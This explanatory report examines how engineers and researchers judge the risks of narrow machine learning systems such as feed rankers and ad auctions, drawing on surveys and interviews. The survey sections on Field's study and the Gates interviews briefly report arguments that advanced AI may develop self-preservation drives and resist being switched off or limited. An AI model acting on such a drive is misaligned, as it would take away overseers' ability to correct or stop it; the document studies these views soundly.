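# How practitioners perceive the risks of narrow machine learning systems in use

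## What is a narrow system, and what does it mean to call one low-risk?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the machine learning that people encounter each day does one job, such as ordering a video feed, picking an advertisement or checking a card payment for fraud. These systems are narrow, meaning that a team builds and deploys each one for a single task or a small set of tasks. General-purpose systems can do many different tasks. The best known are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

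Practitioners, the people who build, run or manage machine learning products, have a reputation for seeing narrow systems as low-risk, especially compared with general-purpose ones. How many of them hold that view, and how justified it is, depend partly on what the terms mean. "Narrow" combines several properties, and "low-risk" can mean three different things.

### Narrow and general-purpose systems

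According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), "narrow AI" was historically the opposite of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human intelligence. A narrow system handled a specific set of tasks, and people usually had to reprogram or reconfigure it when the context changed even slightly. A system can be "general-purpose" without being as broad as AGI, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, warns against confusing the two. It counts a model as general-purpose even if all its tasks lie within one field, such as structural biology, provided they are varied enough.

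Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developers also build the two kinds of system differently. For a narrow system, developers start with a task and collect examples of inputs with the right answers. They train a model to reproduce those answers and hope that it will predict well on new inputs. For a general-purpose model, developers hide words in a text and train the model to fill them in, so the text itself provides the answers. This training produces an internal representation of language that can be used for many tasks the model wasn't trained to do. Because developers of a narrow system have examples with right answers, testers can hold back some of them and count how often the model gets them right. Such a test has a clear target and a known range of inputs, and other people can repeat it. Wang and colleagues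 argue that general-purpose models lack all of these advantages, though they grant that testing narrow systems has its own difficulties.

The line between narrow and general systems is not settled. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that if generality depends on the purposes a system serves, then BlackRock's trading software Aladdin, and probably Google's advertising service AdSense, would count as more general than a language model. The paper leans instead towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) does not count tasks and calls a system narrow if people must do the adapting when the context changes, which makes most of today's large language models narrow too. The number of tasks remains the usual test, and by that test a feed ranker is plainly narrow because it can only give users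 a feed.

A system's range of tasks, its autonomy, and the size of its effects are separate properties, but people who call a system narrow often assume that it also does little without human approval and that its effects stay small. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on separate scales, including generality (the range of tasks), autonomy, and efficacy (the power to change surroundings that matter to people). Their ratings for three example systems follow.

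| System | Range of tasks | Autonomy | Effect on surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Waymo, a driverless car | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The car does fewer kinds of task than the chatbot, but it acts with less supervision and its mistakes are harder to undo. AlphaGo is also narrow, but it can affect only the outcome of a game. The two authors rated these systems using their own judgment, and they describe the efficacy levels as rules of thumb. By their definitions, a recommender, which they did not rate, would probably score low on range of tasks and much higher on autonomy, because nobody approves each feed before a user sees it. It would affect the world through the people who watch, click and buy. Evidence is needed to tell whether doing only a few kinds of task keeps a system's harm small, since this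 does not follow from the definition.

### How a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the large platforms build theirs in much the same way. A single video app can therefore illustrate most of how these systems work.

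When someone opens the app, the system has too many videos to score them all before the page loads. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) put YouTube's library at around a hundred million items, for around a billion users. So a fast and fairly crude model, the candidate generator, first cuts the library down to a few hundred videos that might suit this person.

A slower, more accurate model then scores each candidate by predicting what the user will do. It uses data about the user (such as past viewing), the video, and the moment (such as the time of day and type of device). One model often makes several predictions at once, and *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) gives the chance of a click and the time spent on an item as typical ones. Such measured behaviour, which includes clicks, watch time and shares, is called engagement.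 Platforms rely on it because every item shown produces a measurement almost at once, whereas nobody can measure how one recommendation affected a user's satisfaction a year later. Ranking by clicks can reward misleading thumbnails, which had become common on YouTube before it switched from clicks to expected watch time in 2012.

Next the system combines the predictions into one number:

score = (weight for a like × predicted chance of a like) + (weight for a reshare × predicted chance of a reshare) + …

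The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. Narayanan reports that a reshare on Facebook once counted 30 times as much as a like, and that the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. Such a change can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a like has a weight of 1. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reshare, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reshare. With a reshare weight of 30, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.19, so B ranks higher. With a weight of 1.5, A scores about 0.10 and B about 0.05, so A ranks higher, although the users and the posts are the same.

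X, formerly Twitter, uses the same kind of sum to rank posts in its "For You" feed. The company released the feed's code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The documentation (X, 2026) lists fifteen actions that the model predicts, including blocking, muting and reporting an author, which have negative weights and push a post down. The model's design is borrowed from Grok-1, a general-purpose language model, but the feed is still a narrow system because the model does only one job.

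The system sorts the candidates by score and makes some corrections. X's system, for example, lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and removes posts the user has already seen. The user sees the remaining posts as a ranked list.

Then the app logs which videos the user played, for how long, and which ones they skipped. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves over half a million such records. Engineers use fresh records to retrain the model, often on a fixed schedule, so that it keeps up as tastes and content change. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this routine, based on interviews with 18 machine learning engineers whose products ranged from chatbots to autonomous vehicles.

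Recommenders' predictions about any one person are weak. According to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. He argues that recommenders are powerful because they are accurate in aggregate, across very large numbers of users.

### Feedback loops and A/B tests

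Logging and retraining create a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the behaviour it later trains on. Suppose a ranker puts a cooking video at the top of many feeds. People watch it partly because it is at the top. The log records the views, the next version of the model learns that the video is popular, and the video stays at the top. Engineers try to correct for this. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a correction for such selection bias built into the ranking system of a large video platform. Small differences can still grow. Narayanan suggests that a post 10% more engaging than another might get a hundred times its reach.

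Teams run A/B tests to find out whether a change to the ranker is an improvement. An A/B test is a live experiment that shows two versions of a system to random groups of users and compares the results. A team might give the new ranker to a random 1% of users, keep the old one for another random 1%, and compare average watch time after two weeks. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the ranker. Teams need live tests because a model that does well on stored data does not always do well with real users. Shankar and colleagues note from earlier research that advertising recommenders suit A/B tests because a company can try a new version on a small fraction of its users, while products with greater safety concerns may need extensive simulation first.

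An A/B test captures only what the team measures while the test runs. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, and few tests last a year. The method also relies on one user's behaviour not depending on another's. If a new ranker spreads a false rumour, people with the old ranker will hear it from their friends, and the test may show little difference between the two groups.

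### What an advertising system adds

An advertising system predicts clicks or purchases in much the same way, but its score also depends on what advertisers will pay. The advertiser supplies an ad, a budget, a target audience and a bid, which is the most it will pay for a result such as a click. Each time a user in that audience opens a page, the platform runs an automatic auction among the ads that could fill the space. In a common design, the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance that the user will click, often adjusts the result for the quality of the ad, and shows the ad with the highest score.

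Two advertisers might both choose all adults in one city as their audience. A trucking firm bids $2 per click and a supermarket bids $1. For the first user, the model predicts a 1% chance of a click on the trucking ad and a 3% chance on the supermarket ad, so the ads are worth 2 cents and 3 cents to the platform, and the supermarket wins. The second user has a 2% chance of clicking on the trucking ad and the same 3% chance for the supermarket ad, so the trucking ad is worth 4 cents and wins. Both users belonged to both audiences, yet each saw a different ad. Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which users see an ad, made after the advertiser has set its target audience. Because of this choice, an advertiser can target everyone and still reach only some groups.

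### Other narrow systems

Many narrow systems are used for more important decisions than which video to play next. Banks use fraud detectors that can block a payment. Lenders use credit scores to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Employers use filters that reject job applications before anyone reads them, and landlords screen tenants with similar tools. Hospitals use systems that alert staff when a patient may be about to deteriorate.

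The same technique can have very different stakes depending on how it is used. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) compares an image classifier that helps to diagnose melanoma with one that identifies Lego bricks. It also describes a program that scores pupils' writing. Slight inaccuracy hardly matters when the program gives feedback on ungraded homework, but in a national exam it can make a student lose a place at university.

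### The vocabulary of risk

Safety engineers distinguish between several ideas that people mix together in everyday speech. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a video ranker's ability to recommend dangerous medical advice. Harm is the damage itself, such as a viewer falling ill after following the advice and stopping a necessary drug. Probability is the chance that the harm happens, severity is how bad it is, and exposure is how many people encounter the hazard and how often. Risk combines these. Tan and colleagues use the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of risk as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. They add that risk grows with the scale of deployment and can also grow when people cannot opt out.

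Per-decision harm is the expected harm of one output, such as one ad shown. In the simplest case, it equals the probability of harm times its severity. Aggregate harm is the sum over all outputs and all the people they affect. A tiny per-decision harm can add up to a large aggregate harm if the system produces enough outputs.

The meaning of "low-risk" also depends on who is at risk. In software development, "risk" has traditionally meant danger to the project or the company. Tan and colleagues cite an established list of sixty-four software risks, only two of which concern users. An engineer with that training could call a product low-risk and correctly mean that it is unlikely to fail or lose money.

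### Three meanings of "low-risk"

Even when everyone means risk to the public, "low-risk" can mean that one error does little damage, that the total damage is small, or that the system cannot cause a catastrophe. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Small errors may add up to a large total, and a system that could never cause a catastrophe may still do a lot of ordinary harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a video app makes ten billion recommendations a day and one in ten million leads a viewer to something that seriously hurts them. An engineer on the ranking team calls the system low-risk because nearly every bad recommendation just bores someone for a few seconds, and the chance that any one of them does serious harm is tiny. A colleague who handles user complaints disagrees, because at that rate the app's recommendations lead to serious harm for a thousand people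 a day. They accept the same figures and would predict the same events, but the engineer is talking about per-decision harm and the colleague about aggregate harm. If each of them spelled out the claim, they would disagree only about which quantity should guide the company.

Agreement can mislead in the same way. A researcher who studies catastrophic risk might agree with the engineer that the app is low-risk, because a video ranker cannot design a pathogen or break into a power grid. That researcher could accept the figure of a thousand people a day and still call the app low-risk.

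Each claim needs different evidence. A team can check that single errors do little damage by sampling outputs and examining the bad ones. To show that the total damage is small, it must know how many people the system reaches and what happens to them afterwards, including effects that a two-week A/B test would miss. The claim about catastrophe concerns events that may never have happened, so it rests mainly on an argument about what the system can do and what other systems depend on it.

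## What do surveys show about how AI researchers and engineers judge risk?

Surveys find that most AI researchers think AI's benefits at least match its risks, and that few name human extinction as their main worry. Nearly all the questions concern "AI" as a whole or future machines with very broad abilities, so the answers don't show that researchers regard narrow systems as low-risk. No published survey appears to have asked engineers who build recommendation or advertising systems to rate the risk of their own products.

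The surveys still give indirect evidence. They show which dangers researchers think of first, whether people in companies answer differently from people in universities, and how people's ideas of what AI is relate to how dangerous they think it is.

### Risks weighed against benefits

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from people with papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing in an online repository. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government, so the results mostly describe academics.

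In the survey, 87% of researchers said that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% said that the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public, which the team used for comparison, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of researchers agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, against 36% of the UK public. The comparison is rough, since the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, but the team found no substantial difference on any major issue between researchers based in the UK and the rest.

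The 87% figure combines respondents who think the benefits of AI are larger than the risks with those who think the two are equal. Neither answer means that they consider the risks small, because someone can think that AI is very dangerous and even more useful.

A survey by Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) suggests that many researchers think that. Bao's team surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and, separately, members of the public, then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results as follows.

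| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (sees high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. The "positive" group, which presumably saw high benefits and low risks, made up only about a fifth. Scientists were far more enthusiastic than the public, but this seems to be more because they expect greater benefits than because they believe AI is safe. Like the larger survey, this one includes only people who chose to answer, about 8% of those the team contacted.

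The Pew Research Center's comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the American public also suggests that experts do not consider the risks trivial. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan's team also asked the researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Bias accounted for 4.5%, privacy for 4.0% and existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, for 3.4%. Another 4.0% worried about keeping AI in line with human values or under human control, and 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

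The question allowed only one main worry, so the other 97% may include people who fear an existential catastrophe but worry more about something else, such as unemployment. Concern about catastrophe looks much more common when a survey asks for probabilities. The organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked them, among other things, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

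O'Donovan and colleagues object to the probability question because it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and because the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Those are fair reasons to distrust the exact percentages. But asking people for their single greatest worry also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure how much they worry about everything else.

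Some of the written answers concern narrow systems. One respondent was untroubled by the idea of a rogue superintelligence but worried about people deploying "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit. Another feared the blind use of AI to predict crime or set policy. These researchers saw danger in how people use limited tools now, which is almost the opposite of what practitioners are reputed to worry about. Other answers, such as the complaint that AI can confidently convey wrong information, clearly refer to general-purpose models.

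We cannot tell how many respondents had a recommender or an ad system in mind, because none of the published categories covers feeds, recommendation or advertising. Worries about them could fall under manipulation, misinformation, privacy or profit-driven development. The survey also offered a ready-made list of possible negative effects. Researchers and the UK public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Any of these can involve a narrow system, a general-purpose model or both.

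Nearly a quarter of the written answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that this view treats the technology and its makers as neutral and places the problem in what users do. An engineer with this view could consider a video ranker harmless and blame the people who upload the videos. Most researchers may not go that far, since two-thirds of those in the same survey agreed that the creators of AI systems should bear responsibility for their real-world effects.

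### Companies and universities

O'Donovan's team compared researchers in companies with those in universities to test whether building commercial products makes people less worried about AI, and found a few differences. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They more often named hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and hardly any of them named the environment.

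On other questions the two groups were close. The team found no significant difference in concern about how AI affects different groups in society. When it asked about training data, 43% of researchers in industry and 47% in universities wanted AI companies to need explicit permission from creators. The share who named existential risk was about 3% in both places, according to a post by the survey's main coder, Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

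Researchers in companies seem to think that outsiders overreact, but they are not clearly less worried about particular harms themselves. This is weak evidence about engineers on a ranking or advertising team, because the survey's "firms" include every kind of company and its respondents had all written research papers, which many people who maintain commercial systems never do.

The researchers' views varied more with their expectations about the future of AI than with their employers. Of the sample, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or the control of AI was the main worry of 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% and 10% of these groups, respectively. Those who doubted that AGI is coming were less likely to put catastrophe first, but the survey does not show that they think today's systems are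 safe.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

Sociologists who studied earlier technologies argued that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step away, because they see its faults every day. If that holds for recommenders, the engineers who maintain a ranker should have more doubts about it than the managers who see only its weekly results, despite recommenders' reputation as low-risk. O'Donovan and colleagues read the variety of worries in their survey as support for this theory, but they report no comparison of people at different distances from the same system, which a proper test would require.

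### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field's survey comes closer to explaining why experts disagree, but it had far fewer respondents. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds were academics, about 16% worked in industry and about 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field carried out the project.

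The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found that certain answers tended to go together and described two outlooks. Respondents who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The average scores for six of the statements show how the professional groups differed.

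| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.36 | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
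| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

People in industry leaned towards the tool view on the first two statements. But on average they disagreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and rejected more firmly than either of the other groups the idea that safety work wastes time.

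The industry group is also very small. Sixteen per cent of 111 would be about 18 people, but the averages in the table fit a group of only 14, alongside seven safety researchers. On the first statement, industry respondents averaged 0.3 points higher than academics, a gap that four of the 14 could produce by choosing the next answer up. The two-point gap between industry and safety researchers is much harder to attribute to chance, although it partly reflects where Field found the safety researchers.

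Each outlook is a set of beliefs that tend to go together, but many people hold some from both. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both.

Field's questions concern future AI, and the survey defines AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Calling such a machine a mere tool is a much bolder claim than saying the same of a recommender, which has one job and an off switch. A low score on AGI risk also does not imply a relaxed attitude to narrow systems. One respondent doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI, yet warned that people can deploy AI tools where they don't belong, such as a neural model directly controlling a vehicle. Another thought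 the real danger lay in slow harms to society that accumulate, such as fake news.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of worry?

Field also tested whether the least worried experts knew less about AI safety. Experts rated their familiarity with four AI safety concepts and four machine learning concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.

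Among respondents, 63% either did not know of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight and 33% for the general problem of aligning AI with human values. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. Every respondent knew more than the name of machine learning algorithms, but fewer knew specialised machine learning terms. More than 40% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard theory of training a model by reducing its average error. Part of the gap in safety knowledge therefore comes from ordinary specialisation.

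People who knew AI safety terms worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and safety researchers both worry about the subject and know its vocabulary. The link was also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

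Field then tested whether warnings about technology would change participants' minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts were warnings: a summary of fears about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article on blocking the malicious use of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction and served as a baseline. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Answers moved slightly towards more concern, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance.

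Field suggests that firm worldviews, and perhaps defensiveness, explain the small effect, but the small sample is at least as good an explanation. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

### Interviews from before ChatGPT

Longer conversations seem to have had more effect. In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and published the results and many of the transcripts as *Interviews*. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two major machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. About a fifth worked only in industry.

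Gates asked them to judge two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. As an example, Gates described an AI chief executive told to make a profit without exploiting anyone, and pointed out how hard it is to turn such wishes into a mathematical goal. The second argument was that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them.

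At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the first argument called it valid, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the second called that one valid. Most researchers in computer vision and language processing rejected the first argument, while most of those who worked on robustness, privacy or fairness accepted it. These breakdowns depend heavily on how the analysts sorted people into fields. Among deep learning researchers, 55% did not accept the first argument when the analysts used people's own descriptions of their work, but only 35% when they used academic profiles. Respondents in academia and industry differed little. The breakdown by field had no category for recommender systems.

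Several common objections relied on normal machine learning practice. Some researchers expected testing to catch problems before release, or thought that developers would not write a goal that caused them. Others expected people or other AI systems to keep watch. These hopes are reasonable for narrow systems, which are easier to test, but it is much less certain that they carry over to a system that can do almost anything. About a fifth of the interviewees thought that humanity would never build such a system, most often because they could not see it coming from current progress.

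Researchers can doubt that current AI will lead to general AI and still worry about today's systems. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, a computational neuroscientist says that current tools are "very, very successful in the limited domains that they operate in" but that this success doesn't make them a path to general AI. The interviewee also "completely" agrees with the first argument, because society is unlikely ever to agree on what goal an AI should pursue. Asked about the risks of AI, the interviewee names government surveillance and military targeting, both of which can use narrow systems.

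Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said that the interview, a single conversation of 40 to 60 minutes, had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. However, Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had moved, and there was no comparison group. People who had rejected the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had accepted it. None of the 12 who took action had said during the interview that they would like to work on AI alignment, so stated interest was a poor guide to later action.

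The tallies also depend on judgment. Gates did not ask every interviewee every question and tended to avoid some that seemed likely to frustrate a sceptic. One person sorted most of the answers into themes, without a systematic second check.

### The people and systems that surveys leave out

All these studies found their participants mainly through research papers and conferences, so an engineer who tunes a feed ranker but never publishes has almost no chance of being invited. Interviews with practitioners reach some of these engineers, but in much smaller numbers. People with strong opinions about AI may also be more likely to accept an invitation, and with response rates of around 10% or less, even a modest tendency to do so could distort the results.

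Both recent surveys cover catastrophe and the overall balance of good and bad, but not per-decision or aggregate harm, so even a perfect sample would not show how practitioners judge those harms. Suppose the engineer who called the video app low-risk had taken part in both. She might say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, name misinformation as her main worry and agree that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Her answers would not show whether she thinks her own ranker contributes to misinformation, or how much total harm she believes it does.

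The evidence is also dated, since O'Donovan's survey closed in July 2024 and the Gates interviews took place two years earlier. *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but these were about AI that automates AI research, which is very different from a narrow system such as a feed ranker. No published survey of how researchers judge AI's risks appears to include answers from the summer of 2026 or later, so this evidence cannot show whether opinion has changed recently.

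A direct test of narrow systems' low-risk reputation would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit engineers through the companies that run feeds and ad auctions, and ask them about the system they work on and a widely used chatbot. For each system, the engineers would estimate how much damage a typical serious error does, how many people such errors affect in a year, and how likely the system is to contribute to a catastrophe.

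## Why do engineers who build recommendation and advertising systems often see little risk in them?

Judging by published interviews, engineers who build recommenders at large platforms think these systems can cause harm. But they mostly treat that harm as less urgent than keeping the product running and improving its numbers. The best-supported explanations are that few laws apply, harm is hard to measure, and managers judge projects by other things. Some better-known explanations, such as the idea that engineers picture harm only as physical injury, come from studies of people who build other kinds of software.

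The evidence on advertising is thinner. None of the studies below interviewed advertising engineers as a group, so most of what follows concerns recommenders.

### Interviews with recommender engineers

Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, come closest to studying the engineers who build recommendation and advertising systems. Over three weeks in 2022, they interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviewers started with open questions, such as what a recent project had involved, and raised fairness only later, to see how central it was to people's own descriptions of their work. They took fairness to mean that any differences in how a system treats groups are ethically acceptable. For example, a team might want to give men and women equally good recommendations,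 or to stop popular creators from crowding out newcomers. Because the interviews focused on fairness, they provide little evidence of how the engineers see other harms, such as misinformation or compulsive use.

Once a recommender is live, its engineers are on call and keep testing and improving it. They told Yan's team that they worried mainly about things like uptime, the share of time the service is working. They did not see a fairness problem as that kind of emergency. Every user notices within seconds when a feed goes down, but a feed can be unfair and still load at its usual speed.

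All seven companies had a fairness team, which usually got involved only after the engineers had begun testing a system on real users. Most of the engineers said they could choose whether to act on that team's feedback. One said that if the team asked them to remove a single feature (one of the model's inputs), they would normally just do it, but a request that needed a lot of work would probably lead to a broader discussion first.

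The lawyers joined at the start of a project and told engineers which data they could not use. The engineers treated a "no" from them as final and praised the legal teams for being clear and giving reasons. Feedback from the fairness teams, by contrast, sometimes used unfamiliar terms, referred to an outdated design or described a problem that the engineers did not know how to solve. An engineer who sets such feedback aside does not necessarily think the problem is small.

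Problems that no law covered were the hardest to define. In the United States, racial discrimination is illegal in a system that recommends job candidates, but not in one that recommends romantic partners. No law protects video creators from losing viewers because they are little known. Even where the law set a goal, engineers lacked standard tools for meeting it. Where it didn't, they also had to choose the goal, often for thousands of groups of users whose interests could conflict.

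All 11 engineers said they spent 10% or less of their time on fairness and more than half on building and checking models. One said the negative effects of a former employer's platform were "not so 'bad'" and that the team had no incentive to spend half its time on removing bias. No other quoted engineer came closer to calling a recommender low-risk. Most of the 11 were neutral about having more time for fairness. Another engineer wanted more time but thought the current share made sense from the company's perspective, because work on the "important" metrics had more impact.

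The same engineer also called removing bias the right thing to do, since discrimination by a system might greatly affect the lives of its millions of users. Every participant described fairness as a personal interest and a job requirement. They seem to have believed that the harm could be serious, even though they spent little of their week on it. How engineers spend their time is therefore a poor measure of how risky they think a system is, especially when managers set the priorities.

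Yan and colleagues warn that the people who agreed to an interview probably care more about fairness than a representative sample would. They do not conclude that other recommender engineers feel differently, but they accept that the volunteers may have been more likely to find the work rewarding. If so, 10% may overstate the time a typical engineer gives to fairness. The participants may also have made their companies look better or worse than they were, and a sample of 11 is too small to show how common any attitude is.

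### Problems that people remember only when asked again

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), an older and larger study, shows why a single question about risk can mislead. It reports interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies and a survey of 267 practitioners. Only four interviewees worked on recommenders. The others worked on products such as chatbots, translation and computer vision, so the results describe practitioners in general.

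In their first six interviews, Holstein and colleagues asked product managers whether their teams or customers had ever run into fairness problems. If a manager could not think of any, the interviewer asked whether such problems might exist undetected, and whether anything else surprising had happened. These questions sometimes led managers to realise that they had seen fairness problems but had not thought of them that way.

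An engineer who says that a recommender has caused no harm may be answering in the same way. She may remember a week when the feed kept recommending one kind of video to teenagers, but think of it as a bug that her team fixed. A survey with only one question about harm would record her as having seen none.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver spent years among the makers of music recommenders. In his 2022 book *Computing Taste*, he describes people who want to help listeners find their way through enormous catalogues and help little-known musicians find an audience, but who also want to keep listeners using the product. People who see a recommender as help for someone with too much to choose from will mainly worry about poor suggestions. They may be less likely to consider that a suggestion could please the listener and still do harm.

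### Harm as physical injury

One explanation is that developers associate danger with physical injury, which a feed does not directly cause. The main evidence comes from *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), for which Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies in general software, healthcare, industrial processes, consulting and vehicles. The paper does not describe any of the six as building recommendation or advertising systems.

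All six agreed that considering ethics was useful but said that their development practices did not include it. Most were concerned about possible harm from their systems. But Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that the developers thought mainly of physical harm or direct harm to people, and tended to ignore social, emotional and society-wide effects. Some believed that their system could not do any direct harm even if it went wrong, for instance because it was a purely digital tool for analysing business data. The developer of a medical system, by contrast, felt directly responsible for some users' well-being.

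The recommender engineers in Yan's study did not seem to think this way, though an engineer who did would see little danger in a video feed. They raised social and economic harms. They talked about discrimination, and one wanted the ranker to push down products whose prices were artificially low because a government had subsidised them to gain control of a market. Recommender engineers may still overlook other harms that have no physical form, such as the effects of a feed on mood, but neither study tested that.

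The medical developer also said that the debate about AI ethics did not affect most companies, "excluding maybe Google and some others like that". Engineers could hardly use the same excuse at companies of Google's size, which run many of the largest recommenders.

### Passing responsibility to the user

Vakkuri and colleagues also found that developers gave users the main responsibility for avoiding harm, even when the developers had worked hard to prevent it themselves. They thought a doctor, for example, should judge the system's suggestions before acting on them. Yet they also thought that users had little need to understand how the systems worked. One said that the paper plant workers who used the company's software didn't really know what happened inside it and didn't need to. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that these two views are hard to reconcile, because people can hardly evaluate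 advice if they don't know how the system produced it.

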